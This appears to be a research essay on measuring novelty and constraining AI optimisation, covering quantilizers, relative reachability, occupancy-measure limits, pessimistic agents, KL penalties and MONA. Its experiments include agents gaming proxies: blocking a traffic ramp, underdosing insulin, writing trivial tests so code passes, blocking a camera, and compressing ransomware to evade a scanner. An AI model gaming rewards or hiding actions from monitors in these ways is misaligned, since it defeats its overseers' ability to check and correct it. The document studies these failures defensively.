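Q5E is the most useful model for judging an unfamiliar process, because it requires more evidence when testing can detect less. A manufacturer whose tests catch few faults must also study the product in patients. The EPA's inventory doesn't adjust its requirements this way. It treats a substance as existing if its molecular identity matches a listed one, however little anyone knows about what the particles do.

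But Q5E depends on conditions that are often missing elsewhere. The manufacturer has an earlier version of the same product to compare with, has data from patients who took it, and can stop distributing the new version if something goes wrong. Seeds that have spread into the wild are much harder to recall, so Taleb and colleagues' concern with harm that spreads would support a stricter test for plants. Canada's criteria include weediness and gene flow to other plants, whereas the EU's category 1 criteria deal almost entirely with changes to the DNA.

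The rules also differ in what they use as the familiar case. Under Q5E, a company compares a drug with its own earlier batches, while the EPA checks whether a chemical is on a list. For category 1, the EU compares a plant's DNA changes with what breeding could produce, while Canada compares its traits with those of plants already growing in the country. Suppose a breeder edits wheat to carry a wild relative's gene that helps it survive outside fields. If the inserted gene interrupts nothing, the wheat can qualify for category 1 in Europe. In Canada, the same wheat could count as a plant with novel traits, because the trait is new to the crop and could turn it into a weed.

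## Choosing what a measure of novelty is applied to

Anyone who quantifies novelty faces the same kind of choice as the European and Canadian regulators of edited wheat. A formula can score how far something departs from past experience, but someone must first decide whether to score the end state, single actions, the states a process passes through, or pairs of a state and the action taken in it.

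A measure of novelty applied to end states misses temporary changes. If a kitchen fills with gas for ten minutes and airs out before lunch, its end state is the same as if there had been no gas. The measure also misses anything the description of the end state leaves out.

A measure applied to single actions will flag an odd action immediately, but it can miss the result of many small departures. For example, a driver who keeps steering one degree to the left of where others would steer does almost the same thing as them at each moment, but will eventually leave the road.

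Scoring the states passed through would reveal both the gas in the kitchen and the car in the field. It would still miss an action that the state descriptions don't record. For example, if a water tank's log records only the water level, filling the tank from a neighbour's well produces the same entries as filling it from one's own.

A measure applied to pairs of state and action would show which well the person used. But such measures usually count how often each pair occurs over many runs, without recording which pairs occurred in the same run. Suppose one tank in ten gets additive A and one in ten gets additive B, and the two are poisonous only when mixed. The counts are the same whether the additives always go into the same tank or never do, unless the description of the state includes what is already in the water.

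### A water tank

Suppose people have filled a tank 1,000 times. They used a bucket 899 times and a pump 100 times, and once they made the water by burning hydrogen in oxygen. A standard measure of how surprising an event is, in bits, is $-\log_2 f$, where $f$ is the event's past frequency. An event that always happens scores 0, and each halving of the frequency adds one bit.

| Route | Past cases | Score on the end state | Score on the route |
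|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 899 | 0 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Pump | 100 | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Chemical synthesis | 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits |

All 1,000 cases ended with a full tank, so the end state is equally familiar whichever route led to it, and it scores zero bits. That score depends on describing the end state as "a full tank". If synthesis leaves an empty hydrogen cylinder in the yard, and the description includes the yard, only one case in 1,000 ended that way and its end state also scores 10 bits.

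The scores in the last column depend on the categories. If someone had recorded each bucket by a unique serial number, each would score 10 bits, as much as synthesis. As with the burrito baked at noon, the record should separate only cases that people have a reason to treat differently.

The score also depends on how much counts as one action. Suppose synthesis takes ten steps, such as opening a valve or lighting a burner, and at each step about half of all operators would have done the same thing. Each step then scores 1 bit, while the whole sequence has a frequency of about 1 in 1,000 and scores 10 bits. An overseer who stops any action above 5 bits would stop "synthesise the water" if it were scored as one action, but would allow all ten steps if they were scored separately. Adding up the scores of the steps would fix this, but it would also give long routines high scores for trivial choices.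 Someone who makes forty trips with a bucket and picks a hand at random each time produces a sequence that scores 40 bits.

A frequency estimated from a single past case is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for one case in 1,000 extends from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the score for synthesis could be anywhere from 7.5 to 15 bits.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A score doesn't determine which route an AI should take. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing that uses past frequencies directly. Her example of the danger is an AI that must make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. If it looks for the most profitable action, it might well cause one, although human traders rarely do.

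Her *quantilizer* starts with the actions people customarily take and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$, and picks an action from that fraction at random, in proportion to the customary frequencies. When $q$ is 1, it imitates people. As $q$ gets smaller, it behaves more like an AI that always takes the best-scoring action.

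The rule limits hidden costs. Let $D(a)$ be the customary frequency of action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the chance that the quantilizer takes it. The fraction it keeps has a total frequency of $q$, so dividing by $q$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and no action can have more than $D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the cost of each action and is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

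The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the customary cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives limits of 10 times for $q = 0.1$ and 100 times for $q = 0.01$. The limit holds even if nobody knows what the costs are, which makes the rule attractive to someone worried about side effects that nobody has looked for.

Suppose synthesis serves the goal best, followed by the pump and then the bucket. With $q = 0.1$, the best-scoring tenth of past cases consists of the one synthesis and 99 of the 100 pumps. The quantilizer therefore synthesises the water 1% of the time, pumps it 99% of the time and never uses the bucket. If each synthesis does \$1,000 of unnoticed damage and the other routes do none, the average damage per tank is \$1 under customary practice, \$10 with the quantilizer and \$1,000 with an AI that always takes the best-scoring route.

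Much depends on the choice of $q$. At $q = 0.001$, the best-scoring fraction contains only synthesis, so the quantilizer always chooses it. A limit of ten times the customary harm also offers little reassurance if customary practice already carries a small chance of disaster. And the proof assumes that an action does the same harm however often anyone takes it, which was not true of spreading ammonia fertiliser.

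Suppose that no action may become more than ten times as likely as it usually is. A quantilizer then gets the highest possible score by raising the probability of the best action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. *When to use quantilization* presents this result of Taylor's and adds that there is no limit on the hidden harm an AI can do if it always takes the best-scoring action.

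Best-of-$n$ sampling, a simpler method that developers already use, has a similar limit. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method, in which a model produces $n$ answers and the system keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy. An answer can win only if it appears among the $n$, so its chance of winning is at most $n$ times its usual frequency. With ten draws from the tank's records, synthesis would turn up about 1% of the time, as with the quantilizer. OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, beat answers from the version trained by reinforcement learning.

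The limit weakens if the quantilizer chooses one action at a time. Suppose some harm requires three unusual steps in a row, and people take each step 1% of the time, independently. People then cause the harm one time in a million. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses each step separately may take each one 10% of the time, so it can cause the harm one time in a thousand, 1,000 times the customary rate. If it chooses among whole plans instead, it can cause the harm at most ten times in a million. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how someone specifies the customary actions.

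The specification also matters for another of MIRI's points. An AI content with a good enough result might get it by building a second AI that maximises without restraint. MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid this if handing over to a maximiser is bizarre by customary standards. It would count as bizarre if the list of actions distinguishes "write a program that pursues profit at any cost" from other programs, but as ordinary if the list includes only "write a program", since people do that every day.

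### Relative reachability

How rare an action is does not determine whether it does harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) therefore measures how many options an action destroys. The agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for leaving the world with fewer options than it would otherwise have had.

Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. If $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the *baseline* state used for comparison, and $N$ is the number of possible states, the penalty is

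$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

In a world with three states, a vase can be on a conveyor belt, on the floor or broken. The agent can reach all three states when the vase is on the floor, but only one once it is broken. Breaking a vase that was safe on the floor therefore carries a penalty of $2/3$, even if nobody has told the agent that vases matter. In a larger world, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases would be larger than for breaking one.

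Choosing the baseline is the difficult part. One candidate is the agent's starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for that loss takes the sushi away before he can eat it.

Comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted avoids that problem but causes another. In an environment where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it over the edge, the agent takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back, and the vase breaks. The end state is the same as if the agent had done nothing, so comparing end states gives no penalty. If the penalty also applies to leaving the vase safe, because the vase would otherwise have broken, the agent has a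 positive incentive to put it back.

Krakovna and colleagues solve this with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. When the agent puts the vase back, the alternative is leaving it safely on the floor. The vase is still intact just after the agent puts it back, so they follow both versions of the world forward with the agent idle. The vase breaks only in the version where the agent put it back, and they penalize the agent for the difference.

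The broken vase is part of the end state, as someone who holds the outcome-only view can point out. The damage does not show up when that state is compared with the result of doing nothing, but it would in a comparison with "vase intact". However, someone would have to think of the vase to choose that comparison. The stepwise comparison uses the history, so it detects the damage even if no one has thought of the vase.

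Relative reachability measures how far an action closes off options, not how novel it is. Synthesising water for the first time ever would score 0 if it left every option open, while smashing crockery scores highly although people have always done it. The measure suits the precautionary view, on which novelty matters only as a warning of damage. It also needs a model that predicts what would happen otherwise and a list of states detailed enough to include the drains, both of which are easier to provide for a few squares on a grid than for a kitchen. Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either, since it may mean a crash for an agent driving on a motorway.

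### Limits on occupancy measures

Counting how often a way of acting visits each state, or each pair of state and action, needs no list of lost options. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use such counts to compare a new policy, or way of acting, with a trusted *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. The *occupancy measure* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_\pi(\text{state } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t).$$

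Here $P_\pi$ is the probability when the agent follows $\pi$, so the sum gives the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later steps get less weight. A state-only version leaves out the action.

The researchers assume that a proxy is a reasonable guide under the base policy, meaning that its correlation $r$ with true reward is positive there. Let $J$ be a policy's average reward, $R$ the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. They prove that

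$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe directly. The right side is the improvement in proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The penalty uses the $\chi^2$ divergence, the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over what the new policy does. A policy can exploit the proxy's errors only by doing some things more often than the base policy does, and the divergence limits how much it can gain that way.

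In the tank example, choosing a route is a single decision from a single starting state, so the occupancy measure is the frequency of each route. Always using the pump gives a divergence of $1/0.1-1=9$, and always using synthesis gives $1/0.001-1=999$. Synthesis was three times as novel as the pump in bits, but it is 111 times as novel by this measure.

Suppose the proxy is filling speed, which is 0 for the bucket, 1 for the pump and 5 for synthesis. True value is 0 for the bucket, 1 for the pump and −1.5 for synthesis, because synthesis does damage. Speed and true value have a correlation of 0.80 over the 1,000 past cases, so speed looks like a good guide. For a policy of always pumping, the theorem guarantees that true value rises by at least 1.06 standard deviations, and it actually rises by about 3. For a policy of always synthesising, the proxy rises by 14.5 standard deviations, but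 the deduction is 19, and the theorem guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 5.6. It actually falls by about 5.3.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a broad family of penalties on the difference between two policies' action probabilities cannot provide this kind of guarantee. They construct a task on which each of these penalties fails. The agent begins in a good state, and at every step it has a small chance of moving to a bad state that it can never leave. The proxy wrongly rewards the bad state. Suppose the base policy leaves the good state 1% of the time and the new policy 2% of the time. Their action probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point, but with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the new policy spends a third less time in the good state.

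### What happened in the experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in several simulations, each with a proxy that goes wrong when an agent pursues it without restraint:

- In traffic control, the agent drives some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. Without a limit, a car stops on the ramp for good, so that highway traffic never has to slow down for anyone behind it.
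- In the pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used against COVID-19.
- In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true goal is their health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. The base policy imitates a standard automatic controller.
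- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appears to be watered.

They trained agents with limits on actions, states, or state-action pairs, using several strengths of each limit and five random starts per strength. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength for each limit, using the $\chi^2$ divergence. Higher is better, so −47.6 is better than −74.8.

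| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Limit on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Limit on pairs | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

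The clearest case is glucose control, where an agent with a limit on its actions learned to give slightly less insulin than the base policy would. Each dose was nearly normal, but the shortfall accumulated until the patient's glucose was usually far outside the healthy range. At its best strength, the limit prevented the catastrophic result of −599.0, but the agent still did no better than the base policy. Limits on states or state-action pairs penalised the abnormal glucose levels themselves, and both led to real improvements.

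In traffic, limiting states did much worse than limiting pairs. It prevented the worst behaviour but left the agent barely better than the base policy. At the strength that worked best for pairs, agents limited on states still blocked the ramp, with a median of −42.2. Laidlaw and colleagues prove their theorem for states alone only where rewards depend on the state and not on the action, and merging traffic may not meet that condition. But the gap almost disappears when they use KL divergence, which language model developers normally use and which penalises rare behaviour less severely than $\chi^2$. The medians are then −1.34 for states and −1.25 for pairs. The results for states still varied widely, with about the spread that one disastrous run in five would produce. The experiment therefore shows that limiting states was less dependable in traffic, but it doesn't establish that states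 are the wrong thing to look at there.

In the pandemic results, by contrast, limiting states did slightly better than limiting pairs, including with KL divergence. A plausible explanation is that a limit on pairs keeps the agent close to what governments did in each situation, whereas a limit on states lets it try a different lockdown rule as long as the course of the epidemic looks ordinary. That freedom would help if the governments' usual responses were poor.

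Staying close to custom also gave up very different amounts of improvement in the two tasks. An agent trained on the true reward shows roughly how much improvement was possible, though two of the limits beat that agent in the tomato world. In glucose control, the limit on pairs achieved about 86% of that improvement. In the pandemic simulation, the agents with limits avoided the disaster of −29.57, but the limit on pairs achieved only about 11% of the possible improvement and the limit on states about 16%. Christiano expected a conservative AI to have this kind of disadvantage, and here its size depended on how good the customary policy was.

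These scores are also more favourable than an overseer should expect. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each limit using the true reward, which nobody can see in practice. In glucose control, limiting pairs beat the base policy at only three of the seven strengths they tried. Limiting states did so at two, and limiting actions at none. The strongest limit on pairs scored −113.3, which is worse than the base policy. The theorem rules this out only when the agent finds the best policy and the divergence is exact, but a neural network could only estimate the divergence.

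For language models that answer one prompt at a time, limiting actions is equivalent to limiting pairs, because the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt it sees next. In a test with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a limit lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the $\chi^2$ limit raised it to 16.94. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice to matter again once developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools, since earlier actions then affect later states.

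None of the experiments limited end states alone. A limit on states applies throughout the run, to the glucose level at noon on the third day as much as to the level when the simulation stops. The results count against measuring only actions, but they don't show how an agent would do if its overseers compared only final states. Testing that would require giving the same tasks to agents penalized only for an unusual final state, with a description of that state at least as full as the one the other agents get. Until then, the case against measuring only end states rests on examples like the vase.

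### Matching the measure to the concern

The choice between these measures should depend on why people care about the means. If they want a friend to cook their dinner, the measure has to include actions. If they don't care how it was made and worry only about side effects, the states passed through are usually more informative, provided the measure follows them for long enough. The discount factor can undermine this unnoticed. It was 0.99 in all of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations except the language-model one, so what happens after 500 steps counts for less than 1% of what happens at the start. A contaminant that makes people ill a year later would hardly affect the score.

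Someone who holds the outcome-only view can apply the measure of novelty to a full description of the end state. That description would not be enough for Sen's garden-party guest, because she cares who chose her chair and the description leaves that out.

All the measures based on frequency work poorly for a means that nobody has used. Its past frequency is zero, so its score in bits is infinite. A quantilizer never selects it, and Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem applies only to policies that avoid every pair the base policy never visits. A new brand of pump and a machine that assembles water from atoms therefore get the same score.

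The simplest fix is to add one imaginary case to every route, including the untried one. An untried route then scores about 10 bits and synthesis about 9, but the new pump and the molecular machine still score the same. Broader categories can separate them. If past cases are recorded as "a motor moved water from a well", the new pump has 100 of them and the molecular machine has none. But "a machine filled the tank" would be an equally good description, and it covers both.

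Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence in a way that reduces the need to choose categories by hand. They train a neural network to tell the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and they penalise the agent more for behaviour that the network can easily recognise as new. Behaviour that closely resembles the base policy's gets little penalty even if it has never occurred before, so a new pump would probably add little. But the network can detect differences only in the features it observes, and a change as ordinary as Showa Denko's cut in carbon powder might not stand out.

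## Deciding what to do with an unfamiliar step in a plan

Suppose an AI's plan for making lunch includes starting a nanomachine, and its overseer knows this step is unfamiliar. The overseer could forbid the step, leaving the AI to cook. It could instead penalize the step, so that the AI would use the machine only if the advantage over cooking outweighed the penalty. The AI could also report the step and let a person decide, or the overseer could allow the step only after understanding why it would help.

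### Forbidding unprecedented events

A list of forbidden steps covers only what its author thought of. Allowing only what a trusted person has already done in the same situation doesn't work either, because in a complicated world the same situation almost never recurs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids unprecedented events without such a list.

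The agent considers many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. It gives every model a weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. To make a decision, it keeps the most heavily weighted models until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, and ignores the rest. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of the models it has kept:

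$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the agent has two models of the nanomachine. In the first, which has 98% of the weight, the machine makes a lunch worth 0.9, while a cook's lunch is worth 0.8. The second, which has 2%, makes the same predictions until someone starts the machine, after which every reward is zero. No evidence from before then can distinguish the two models. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps only the first model and uses the machine. With $\beta=0.99$, it keeps both, so the machine's worst case is 0 and the agent cooks.

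Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a model like the second one for every event the agent might cause. They define an event as a set of histories, each ending with the action just taken. The event happens when the actual history is in that set, and it is unprecedented if it has never happened before. "A nanomachine starts running" and "someone falls ill after lunch" can therefore both be events. For every event that a computer can recognise within certain limits of time and memory, the agent has a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward afterwards. While the agent keeps that model, it will not choose an action that causes the event.

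The chance that the agent never causes a given event for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E},$$

where $w_E$ is the weight the agent initially gives to the model in which that event ends all reward. If $w_E$ is 1/1,000, then $\beta$ must be 0.99999 for the guarantee to reach 99%. Agents of this kind usually give less weight to models that take longer to describe, so the guarantee is stronger for simple events than for elaborate ones. This partly deals with the burrito baked at 12:05, which is unprecedented only under a description that includes the date and the minute.

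An agent this cautious would rarely try anything, so it has a mentor, who can be a person or a policy that people already know to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide if every option has a worst case of zero. It may also do so when it thinks the mentor would probably earn much more than it would by following its own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of it asking the mentor falls towards zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can also do better, as in their example of a mentor who flips a fair coin although heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

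The main drawback is that the agent avoids causing anything that has never happened before, whether harmful or harmless, so the mentor has to be the first to cause any useful new event. The guarantee also doesn't cover disasters that have happened before, and it stops covering an event once the mentor has caused it. If the mentor starts one nanomachine as a test, the agent is free to start the next one. People are safe from a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it either.

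Nobody can run this agent in practice. It would have to weigh an infinite set of world-models and find the policy with the best worst case over the whole future. Cohen and Hutter know of no feasible way to do that unless the set of models is very simple. Their performance results hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. An engineer could approximate the agent with a smaller set of models, but would lose the guarantee if the set left out the models in which new events end badly.

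### Penalising departures from custom

A penalty allows an unfamiliar step when the benefit is large enough. In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues penalized an agent according to how far it departed from a base policy. Developers of language models use a similar penalty, but their base policy is a model that imitates people, because they can't compute what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that such a penalty constrains an agent very little in new situations.

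KL divergence measures how far an agent's policy departs from a base policy. It is the average strength of the evidence, in the agent's actions, that the agent, rather than the base policy, chose them. If the base policy never does something, any policy that might do it is infinitely far away. A limit on divergence from trusted people would therefore rule out everything those people never do. But an imitator of these people has seen only a sample of their behaviour. In a situation unlike any in the sample, it has to give some probability to actions they would never take, and the agent can take one of those actions while staying close to the imitator.

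Cohen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for simple behaviour. An imitator that has watched people who have never seen snow cannot exclude the hypothesis that they behave normally until the first snowfall and then do whatever earns the highest score. A careful reasoner gives more credence to hypotheses that are short to state, and "earn the highest score" is short.

The proof assumes an ideal imitator that weights every hypothesis by the length of the computer program needed to express it. After any unprecedented event, there is a policy that earns almost the highest possible score while staying close to the imitator. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the combined length of descriptions of the goal, the event, and a number that depends on how high a score the policy must reach, plus a small constant. If these add up to 30 bits, the imitator gives this behaviour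 a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the agent can follow the policy for the rest of its life with a total divergence of about 21 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

The bound does not depend on how well the people behaved or how long the agent will run. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest of these grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

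An experiment tested for this effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. A program scored the sentiment of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, or word fragments, during which the teacher could depart from Mixtral's usual behaviour by up to 10 or 20 nats in total.

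The teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The teacher used most of its allowance on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the allowance. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation.

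A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher's behaviour diverged more from human behaviour than from that of the model that imitates humans.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The version with less room to optimise usually won:

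| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral over the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

When conversations were longer but the total divergence allowed was the same, the average divergence per token was smaller. Silences were still about as frequent with an allowance of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. An overseer who checks only the average departure per step could therefore miss an agent that makes one large departure and then keeps behaving the new way.

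The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, while incurring only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test whether the highest-scoring behaviour is usually simple, which the theoretical argument also depends on.

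The researchers had trouble setting a penalty for divergence. When they applied a fixed penalty at each token, the agent ignored it after finding a rewarding strategy. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything useful, so they switched to a fixed limit on total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues propose making the imitator pessimistic. Suppose three equally plausible models of a person give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and gets 1%. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest figure, 0%, so the agent cannot take the action. Where the plausible models disagree, the lowest figures for all the actions add up to less than 100%, and the agent can use the remaining probability to ask for help. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator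 also stays within that distance of the person. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that a small collection of models might be a start, but they hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

Another option is to make the reward pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal when the reward was an ordinary proxy, but policies trained on a pessimistic reward did better without it and performed well despite diverging far from the reference policy. So distance from custom is a poor guide to harm when the reward is reliable. But overseers who worry about side effects that nobody has looked for can't easily know that the reward is reliable.

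### Asking a person to check

In Yudkowsky's flagging proposal on Arbital, the AI looks for the best plan and marks any steps that are not conservative. If every other way of making the burrito has worse side effects than using the nanomachine, the AI keeps that plan but shows the user the critical step and waits before acting. It can also report that it expects an unusual result, such as a burrito unlike the examples it learned from.

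If the rule for what counts as unfamiliar classes a dangerous plan as ordinary, nobody receives a report about it. Arbital suggests also flagging any plan that is the only conservative one with some further property the AI is looking for. But every planned event is special in that the AI planned it, so this rule might flag everything.

On human review, Arbital mentions only "the standard problems with user checking", one of which is the number of reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that one flagged step in 1,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 reports, the reviewer stops nine harmful steps and misses one, but also rejects about 500 harmless steps, so 98% of the rejections are mistakes. A reviewer who learns this will be tempted to approve more readily, and will then miss more of the harmful steps.

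Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to judge a plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if it is so complicated that they would never carry it out themselves. Someone can therefore be a safe mentor for an AI and still miss the danger in its plan. That is a reason to ask people what they would do, as well as whether the AI's plan looks acceptable.

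A plan can also pass if the reviewer sees it in pieces, as the plan to synthesise water in ten ordinary steps would have. A useful report would show the unfamiliar step within the whole plan, along with the best familiar alternative and what would be lost by choosing it. If cooking is nearly as good as using the nanomachine, the reviewer could then reject the nanomachine without proving that it is dangerous.

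Training the AI on the reviewer's decisions, much as Christiano suggested letting a system learn from rejected plans, may make the review less reliable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose task is to make money and which begins sending out ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code. If developers then use the scanner's alarms as a training signal, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent that loses reward whenever a reviewer objects could likewise learn to write reports that hide the objectionable part. The reviewer would see fewer alarming plans, but the plans would not necessarily be safer.

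### Approval before the outcome is known

Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid this with *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward $r^I$ and for an approval score $r^A$, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. At step $t$, the two methods therefore maximise

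$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t+r^A_t.$$

In MONA training, an action that prepares a later trick gets no credit when the trick succeeds. The agent can still learn long plans, including ones with unfamiliar steps, provided the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile. MONA does not block an unapproved step after training. It removes one reason for an agent to learn such steps, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might take them for other reasons.

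One of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote the solution. A second language model scored the tests on validity and correctness, and the solution's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. The first model could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. For example, if the task was to count certain items in a list, it could test only lists where the answer is zero, then write a program that always returns zero.

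With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests it had not seen. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on those unseen tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same scoring, so the difference came from whether the program's score counted towards the earlier choice of tests.

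Suppose, using invented figures, that the overseer scores trivial tests 0.90 and thorough ones 0.95, and that the programs then score 1.00 and 0.60. Ordinary training uses the totals, 1.90 and 1.55, so it favours the trivial tests. MONA uses only the scores for the tests, so it favours the thorough ones. This result depends on the overseer liking thorough tests at least slightly better. If both sets of tests scored 0.95, MONA would give the agent no reason to choose either.

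Filan (2025) put this objection to David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in an interview. Lindner said the scoring model had instructions to judge correctness but probably also gave thorough tests higher scores, and this was probably the main reason MONA worked there. The team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He argued that the scoring model was a fair stand-in for a person, who would also find trivial tests odd even without spotting the trick. That is plausible when the preparation for a trick looks strange, but such a reaction offers less protection when the preparation looks like good work.

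Filan also raised the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that the overseer's forecast can be wrong. An overseer might approve the first paragraph of a book, expecting the book to sell well, without realising that it is turning into propaganda. Approval would then favour the propaganda even though the agent gets no credit for sales.

MONA also does nothing to prevent a harmful act that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could list the expected answers in its program, so the team penalized long programs to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small to do unacceptable harm. That is difficult if the step is to release a machine that copies itself, because the release may take only a moment.

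They also warn that the approval score should not depend on the actual results of the agent's action, because the agent would again have a reason to influence those results. The overseer may consult experts or commission research beforehand, but delegating the forecast is risky. Traders in a prediction market, for example, might foresee that a trick will earn a high reward and bid up its price, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

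The one independent follow-up so far is small. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used another of the original tasks, in which an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original team's released data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA. Those MONA runs used a perfect overseer, which Heath replaced with simple classifiers trained on examples. His best run had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most of his results come from single runs. An agent that mostly fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer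 is enough.

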